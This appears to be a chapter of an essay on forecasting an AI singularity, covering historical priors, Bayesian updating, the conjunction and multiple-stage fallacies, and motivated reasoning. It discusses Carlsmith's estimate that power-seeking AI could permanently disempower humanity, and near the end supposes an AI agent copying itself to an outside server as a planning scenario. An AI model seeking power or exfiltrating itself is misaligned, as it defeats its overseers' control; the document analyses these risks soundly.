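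Someone who considers only recent growth would reach a very different conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and nothing in that record suggests an economy that doubles in weeks. But the conclusion depends on where the record starts. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output took from the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took longer. The list suggests acceleration overall but a slowdown in the last few entries. The early data are also very poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had modelled this history doubted that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than informal argument.

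Singularity forecasts can also be compared, less flatteringly, with predictions of a new world or the end of this one. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a critic who dismissed the singularity by claiming that such beliefs had a 0 percent success rate. Forecasts of runaway progress have failed before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

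A long run of failed predictions is a reason for a low prior, but not for a prior of zero. These predictions include both religious prophecies and extrapolations from data, and the failure of one kind is little evidence about the other. Also, nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with a new one. A commenter on his essay suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the future event. The commenter thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI then looked weak. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical facts. This is plausible for starting probabilities, since the details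 of a computer program don't determine whether to compare it with the steam engine or with failed prophecies. But people should still revise those probabilities as they learn technical facts.

### A prior from the history of technology

In 2021 Tom Davidson tried to derive a starting probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the record of new technologies. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI is a milestone on the way to a singularity, so a starting probability for AGI is not a starting probability for the singularity itself.

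*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year of research since the field began in 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. All 64 trials up to 2020 failed. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). This gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

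Laplace's rule is far too generous at the beginning. Before any trials it gives a 50 percent chance of success, so in 1956 it would have implied a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. With months instead of years as the trials, the figure rises to 99 percent. Davidson therefore replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen from reference classes. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

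1 / (N + n/v)

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually set v to 1. With N = 300, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8 percent

since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

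The result depends most on N. It is 12 percent when N = 50 and 1.5 percent when N = 1,000. Davidson's most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also considered technologies that transformed work and society, which are rare enough to keep the annual chance below about 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had better data, with about 1 in 170 solved each year, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He called all of these arguments fairly weak.

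Davidson also counted trials by researchers' working years and by the computing power used to develop AI. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials. The central estimates were 8 and 15 percent respectively. His overall estimate in March 2021 was 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

These historical estimates deliberately leave out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. Repeating the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2026, with six more failures and ten years left, gives 2.6 percent by 2036. The figure has fallen since 2021 because fewer years remain, and AI systems released since then do not affect it. A reader of a LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI.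 Trials are an artificial way to describe research, but the calculation is still useful for identifying what a sceptic has to believe. Seventy years without success is weak evidence against AGI if nobody expected quick success. In Davidson's framework, anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5 percent chance by 2036 must have thought that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years from 1956.

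#### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because growing knowledge strongly influences history and we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against forecasts of superintelligence. When a critic replied that climate scientists predict conditions in 2100, the essay answered that AI forecasts depend on trends that eventually stop, unlike climate forecasts, which depend on physical laws that hold everywhere.

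Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what a future AI system will be like, but it is a weaker objection to estimating probabilities. Mathematicians can't know next year's proofs, but they can estimate how many old conjectures they will solve. Popper also allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. And a person who refuses to state a probability still has to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to consult, but someone still had to decide whether to launch, and that meant judging the risk from the evidence available.

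### Allowing for a flawed argument

A prior is also what remains when a specific argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

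Suppose someone thinks the case for an intelligence explosion, if sound, makes one 90 percent likely. They give the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound, and would otherwise give the explosion a 2 percent chance. Their overall probability should be

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.46

Doubt about the argument has cut the probability roughly in half. If Thorstad's criticisms then persuade this person that the argument has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, the total falls to about 11 percent. It can't fall below 2 percent, however bad the argument is, because the conclusion could still be true if the argument for it is unsound. The 2 percent has to be estimated from something other than the argument, such as a reference class. If it were 20 percent, the original total would be 55 percent instead of 46.

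The formula also applies to the growth equations. Li and colleagues calculated a 74 percent chance that r is above 1, on the assumption that the standard model describes AI research. Someone who thinks chips will limit research regardless of r should give a runaway explosion a probability below 74 percent.

#### When doubt makes a disaster more likely

Doubt about an argument can raise a tiny probability. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

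Before the particle collider RHIC opened at Brookhaven, in New York, a study estimated that the chance of its producing matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the study's argument. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even in a universe where most planets were destroyed. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so the study's conclusion held even though its argument was faulty.

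*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from the larger collider at CERN would cause disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The published safety case for black holes at CERN had three parts. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate. If they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and we would then already know from cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that grow quickly.

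Anyone who thinks a runaway explosion is impossible because some bottleneck must stop it is in a similar position to Mangano, but is relying on theory that is much less well tested. An argument from bottlenecks can justify a low probability, but "one in a million" would require more confidence in economics than anyone should have. Allowing for a mistaken argument has little effect on moderate probabilities. If an argument puts a risk at 10 percent, a small chance of error may only change the estimate to 10.001 percent.

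### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If even tiny probabilities matter when the stakes are high enough, a large enough promise or threat can make a person do almost anything. In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Suppose the threat is against 100 billion billion people and has one chance in a million billion of being true. Paying then saves 100,000 lives on average, and if that isn't enough to persuade someone to pay, the stranger can name a larger number. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising ever greater rewards.

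Ord and colleagues faced a version of this objection, since no one can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Someone can answer the mugger similarly, by supposing that he is equally likely to punish people who pay. This reply works only if the probabilities balance, because even a small difference is enormous when multiplied by an enormous number of lives.

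Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a more general answer in 2011. He argued that we should pull an estimate back towards what is normal for its class, and pull it further the weaker its support. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s₀, and the estimate has a standard error of s, the adjusted value is

estimate × s₀² / (s₀² + s²)

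Suppose projects of some kind usually have an effect of around 0, with s₀ = 1. A careful study that finds an effect of 10, with an error of 1, gives an adjusted value of 5. A rough guess of 10, with an error of 10, gives only 0.1. If the guess and its error both rise to 1,000, the adjusted value falls to 0.001. A bigger promise with no better support is therefore worth less, so the mugger's argument fails.

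The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Some quantities, such as book sales, don't follow a bell curve. A few books sell thousands of times as many copies as the typical book, and a publisher who assumed a bell curve would wrongly rule out bestsellers. Whether the effects of new technologies are distributed like book sales is close to the original question about the singularity, so shrinkage cannot answer it.

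*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the subject as a mugging, but the arguments for those probabilities may still be unsound, and some appeals to enormous stakes still rely on tiny probabilities. If 100 billion trillion future lives are at risk, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Arguing for the action on that basis is a Pascal's mugging even if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, because the relevant probability is the chance that the action makes a difference.

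### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

People often dismiss talk of a singularity with the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes's rule makes the slogan precise. Write the starting probability as odds, then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

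A claim that starts with a probability of one in a thousand has odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises its probability to only about 9 percent. Reaching 50 percent takes a ratio of 999, and reaching 95 percent takes about 19,000, so the slogan is right that an improbable claim needs strong evidence.

Strong evidence can look ordinary. Suppose a lottery draws one of ten million numbers, and a newspaper prints the right one 99 percent of the time. The chance that any particular number won was one in ten million, but after reading the paper we should be 99 percent sure of the number it printed. A misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, so the paper was very unlikely to print this one by mistake. Modest evidence can also add up. Ten independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 1,024.

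The table shows how the same evidence affects people with different priors. The 8 percent is Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, and the 20 percent comes from Laplace's rule.

| Starting probability | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate for AI because it depends on what we would expect to see if no explosion were coming. Suppose faster growth in AI time horizons had an 80 percent chance of appearing before an explosion and a 40 percent chance of appearing without one, since a new training method could also cause it. The ratio would then be 2, which would raise an 8 percent prior to 15 percent. We can't simply double the odds again for the similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a new training method for programming and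 mathematics would raise both measures together.

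## How detailed scenarios distort judgements of probability

To estimate a likelihood ratio for AI, we have to imagine how the world would look if an explosion were on its way, and most people do this by telling themselves a story. Compare two claims about the future:

- A company will automate all of its AI research by 2032.
- A rival will steal a company's best model, the government will respond by giving the company emergency access to computing power, and the company will automate all of its AI research by 2032.

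The second claim sounds more like something that could happen, because it supplies a cause. But it can't be more probable than the first. Whenever the second comes true the first does too, and a company might also automate its research without any theft. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since the last term is at most 1, adding B never raises the probability.

The probability of a whole story falls quickly as the number of uncertain steps grows. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that they all happen is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The table gives the same calculation for other stories.

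| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge how well a description fits Linda and report the answer as a probability.

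Some psychologists have objected that the students understood the logic but read "probable" as "plausible", or took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by offering students a bet that didn't use the word "probable". The bet involved a die with four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, but it contains more green and so looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer one. Misread wording can't explain these bets, though it may explain some of the answers about Linda.

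The experiments on forecasting are more relevant to forecasts of the singularity. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered the combination of a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means) for this pair and two others. The last row comes from a similar experiment with 245 students.

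| Outcome | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| 30 percent drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1%, after a Californian earthquake |

The forecasters judged the invasion and the break together to be more than three times as likely as the break alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. This makes the result more worrying for readers of scenarios, who normally have no shorter version to compare.

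Tversky and Kahneman suggest that readers naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded. That probability seems fairly high, so it raises readers' estimate of the chance that both events will happen. The effect was smaller for oil, probably because anyone who imagines a large drop in consumption already thinks of high prices. In related problems about crimes, they found that a motive made an act seem more likely if it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind unprompted, which are the same qualities a good scenario writer looks for in a cause.

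The experimenters designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. Training in statistics helps. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements about Linda, only 36 percent committed the fallacy.

### Imagining and unpacking

Just imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season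 game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's results did not differ. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference.

In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They also found an effect on behaviour. Homeowners who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had only heard about its benefits. In later experiments, other researchers found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect, which matters for people who spend years thinking about one future.

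Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

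Listing the ways in which an event could happen, called "unpacking" in support theory, tends to increase people's support for the hypothesis that it will happen. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes". The judged probability of an outcome is its share of the total support, so unpacking can change it even if the reader learns nothing new. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for an AI catastrophe and 9 for no catastrophe, which gives a judged probability of 10 percent. An essay then describes four routes to catastrophe, and the reader gives each a support of 1. The judged probability rises to 4/13, or 31 percent. If the essay had instead described ways to avoid catastrophe and doubled the support for that side, the probability would have fallen to 1/19, or about 5 percent.

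Tversky and Koehler ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that readers take a long list as a hint that the author thinks the event likely. They had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no such hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

The evidence since then is mixed. Unpacking increased estimates of carbon dioxide emissions in *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), an experiment about travel. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) found no increase among 162 students in Britain and the United States. One problem described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked some students how likely she was to hate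 some types of pet. Other students judged the chance that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the problems, the average judgement was 56.2 for the plain question, 57.3 when the question mentioned a typical case such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when it mentioned an untypical case such as horses.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people already have typical cases of a category in mind, so listing examples adds nothing to their estimate of its probability unless the list reminds them of something they had overlooked. An unusual example can make the whole category seem less likely. Detail can therefore distort a judgement in either direction, depending on whether it seems to fit the category.

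### Tetlock's scenario exercise

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts avoid these errors when they consider many scenarios at once. The test was part of the long study of expert forecasts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were normally the better forecasters.

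*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise from around the time of the referendum on independence for Quebec. When experts were asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into many branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness. The probabilities of the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. The foxes' willingness to see how each story might come true, normally an advantage, led them to give almost every branch too high a probability.

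The experts then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level. Rescaling restores the original probabilities only if branching has inflated both sides in the same proportion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 percent chance of a break-up, and after branching, the routes to a break-up add up to 60 percent and the routes to a united Canada to 98 percent. Dividing both figures by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 percent, but the chance of a break-up is now 38 percent, almost double the original figure.

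### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can also misuse the method of multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put his chance at about 2 percent. Trump won. One surprise does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was at fault and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk quotes his diagnosis and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

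Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people forget to judge later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose four students in five know a subject and pass every test, while the fifth knows nothing and always fails. A random student has an 80 percent chance of passing any one of ten tests and the same chance of passing all ten, because anyone who passes the first will pass the rest. Multiplying the ten chances together would wrongly give 11 percent. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their view of him much less than seeing him do it.

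He also complains that people overlook alternative routes. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has an 11 percent chance, the outcome has a 29 percent chance. Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. For a ten-step outcome to have a 90 percent probability, each step needs a probability of about 99 percent. Someone who considers anything above 95 percent overconfident can't get past 60 percent for the ten steps, and a motivated sceptic can lower the total further by adding steps.

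The example Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replies that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one serious route to revival. He admits that it is hard to imagine oneself already convinced by events, and that his first version gave too much weight to miscellaneous failures. But he says businesses routinely multiply the rates for each stage to estimate how many people will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

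The business comparison supports the method when each stage has its own data. A shop can count how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those pay. Nobody has such counts for an intelligence explosion, so the errors that Yudkowsky describes are more likely. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, using AI takeover as an example.

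Listing routes can mislead just as badly in the other direction. Twenty independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 64 percent chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each is 1 percent, the combined chance is only 18 percent. The unpacking experiments suggest that people who have just read a list of routes may well overestimate the probability of each one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

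The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from humanity in a way that destroys its long-term prospects. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

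| Premise | Chance | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
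| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six premises has a probability of at least 40 percent, but the conclusion has a probability of only about 5 percent. A reader who met the same six steps as a story might well have guessed a much higher figure. The table also shows which estimates an optimist disagrees with.

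Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional, so Yudkowsky's first complaint applies only if Carlsmith adjusted them too little for the earlier premises being true. To see how large the adjustment can be, suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have a 75 percent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 5 percent chance. Each premise then has a 40 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 6 percent. But if the third premise is true, control is almost certainly hard. The fourth premise then has a 71 percent chance and, if that is also true, the fifth has a 75 percent chance, which makes the chance of all three 21 percent. Carlsmith did raise the fourth premise to 65 percent, but put the fifth at 40 percent. The lower figure for the fifth is defensible if people would respond to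 the damage in the fourth premise before the systems gained control, since that response is a separate obstacle.

Alternative routes are a clearer objection to the total. A reckless developer could deploy a dangerous system even if most developers had no strong incentive to. The estimate also covers only one kind of disaster, not all the risk from AI.

Small changes in the inputs also change the result a great deal. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the overall estimate to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people can tell a 40 percent chance from a 50 percent one on such questions. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, about what the five increases would produce. His calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding whether the probability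 is nearer 2 percent or 12 percent.

The conjunction fallacy is an error about the probability that a story happens as told, while the multiple-stage fallacy is an error about the probability of its outcome. Adding steps to the story lowers the first probability but not necessarily the second, because other stories may lead to the same outcome. A reader can therefore reject every detail of a scenario such as *AI 2027* and still have learned little about whether AI research will accelerate out of control.

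### Errors that hide extreme change

Some mistakes make extreme change seem less likely than it is. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it helped.

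This mistake is easy to make with AI trends. If a quantity doubles every four months, it rises from 1 to 8 in a year. Someone who expects it to gain another 7 each year will predict 29 after three more years, but at the same doubling time it reaches 4,096. The error affects estimates of where a trend leads if it continues, which is a separate question from whether it will.

People also dismiss ideas because they sound absurd. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. It printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Tversky and Kahneman describe a general tendency to underestimate the probability of events that don't fit our model of how things happen. People judge probability by resemblance, which makes Linda the feminist bank teller seem likely and a future unlike anything they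 remember seem unlikely.

Sounding absurd is still some evidence against a claim. Most proposals that sound like perpetual motion don't work, and we remember Goddard because he was right. But an idea can sound absurd because it conflicts with well-tested physics or because it is unfamiliar, and only the first is a good reason to reject it. The experiment about Sarah also suggests that if people who warn about AI illustrate a takeover with swarms of microscopic robots, listeners may lower their estimate of the probability of every kind of takeover, including more ordinary ones that need no robots.

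Tversky and Kahneman note that when people think in scenarios, an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A company's plan for safely automating its research may look convincing for this reason.

### Using scenarios safely

Military and business planners use scenarios mainly to prepare for events, and for this purpose a scenario does not have to be probable. In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in which producing countries forced up the price of oil. When the price roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do. This is the standard success story of scenario planning, but it is subject to a selection effect, because people rarely write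 about companies that prepared well for a shock that never came.

A scenario can also uncover gaps in a plan. Suppose a company imagines that its monitoring software detects an AI agent copying itself to an outside server at three on a Sunday morning. The company must then work out who can shut down the system, whether that person can be reached, and what happens to customers who depend on it. If nobody knows, the exercise was worthwhile even if that exact scenario has only a one in ten thousand chance of occurring.

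Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on a probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate one. A few habits reduce the danger:

- Write down a probability for the outcome before reading or writing any scenario, and explain any later change. The foxes in Tetlock's exercise would have done better to keep their first answers.
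- Write several scenarios that end differently, including one in which progress slows and nothing dramatic happens, and give them similar amounts of detail.
- State the probability of each scenario, include "something else" as an option, and check that the total is 1. If it was far above 1, go back to the first estimate instead of just rescaling.

Methods for producing several scenarios vary widely in the resources they need. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) compares four techniques. One handles 30 to 50 scenarios but needs 15 to 20 experts and produces no numbers. Gruetzemacher prefers judgmental distillation mapping, which handles 6 to 30 scenarios and is meant for cases that require probabilities, though it also needs considerable resources and a diverse group of experts.

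Short training may be enough to improve individuals' judgement. In *Better forecasting*, Collins says that participants in the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting study, had less than an hour of training a year. Some learned a scenario method that included exploring assumptions, considering best and worst cases and making the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 percent. Collins says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training a rare exception.

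Thinking in numbers of cases also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, but 65 percent of the students gave a larger one. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 percent made this error. The error rate fell to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating the overlap. A forecaster can apply this to a scenario by imagining 100 possible futures and counting first those in which AI research is fully automated by 2032, then those among them in which a theft comes before the automation.

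## Fear, hope and group pressure in thinking about extreme futures

Most people who write about a singularity have a stake in whether it happens. They may hope that superhuman machines will save them from dying, fear that the machines will kill their children, or own shares in a company that is building them. These motives don't make a claim about AI true or false, but they affect how much other people can learn from the fact that someone believes it.

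### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In both, he found writers who feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and promise that people will live there in new and better bodies. In the modern version, the new body may be a computer that runs a copy of a person's mind.

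Kurzweil's account of the singularity is easy to compare to religion. Fisher and Severini describe how he traces a growth of order from the Big Bang to the singularity, which he calls our "destiny". Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks" and sees infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality behind the idea. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that warnings of AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research".

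Singularity forecasts do resemble religious prophecies about the end of the world, but the resemblance doesn't show that they are false. An astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for Earth would also announce that the world was about to end, and other astronomers would respond by checking the orbit. Likewise, people's hopes don't affect whether the returns ratio r is above or below 1. The comparison also fits some arguments much better than others. Good's argument about machines that design machines, for example, doesn't involve eternal life. The comparison can, however, weaken the evidence from the number of believers. If stories about the end of the present world attract people regardless of the evidence, the singularity would have many believers even if the arguments for it were bad.

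People who make the comparison often add that failed prophecies strengthen belief. The usual source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group that had formed around Dorothy Martin, who predicted an apocalyptic flood in 1954 and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. They claimed that when neither arrived, the group held to its beliefs more firmly and began to recruit.

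In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly argues that the opposite happened: Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. He drew on Festinger's papers, which became available in early 2025. According to Bunk, a history website, he also found evidence that the researchers had manipulated the group. Riecken quickly gained high status in it, and members called him "Brother Henry". A group that its observers helped to direct is poor evidence of how believers behave, even if other scholars dispute parts of Kelly's reading. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal group that had waited in shelters for a nuclear war that never came. Its members kept their faith but did not try to convert anyone.

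Unlike the believers in Festinger's book, at least one prominent AI forecaster has changed his forecast in response to evidence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said around the end of 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his own estimate to about 2030. During 2026, as evidence of acceleration came in, he moved it earlier.

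### Hope, income and company

Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing needs it to arrive before they die, so they will find a forecast that is too early more welcome than one that is too late. Survey data can test whether forecasters tend to place AI within their own lifetimes. The thought of death can also make people avoid the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists "mortality avoidance", the reluctance to think about dying, among the reasons why warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public.

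Money and status are easier to observe. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) mentions that people who warn about AI may exaggerate to gain relevance or funding. The head of an institute for preventing AI catastrophe would need a new career if the danger disappeared. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of supporting regulation because it would protect them from new competitors.

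Anthropic's high share price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. When trading began on 19 November, investors pushed the shares 17 percent above the offer price, although the company's founders have warned of catastrophe. Shares pay out only in futures where people survive, so an investor who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of extinction can ignore that outcome and buy anyway.

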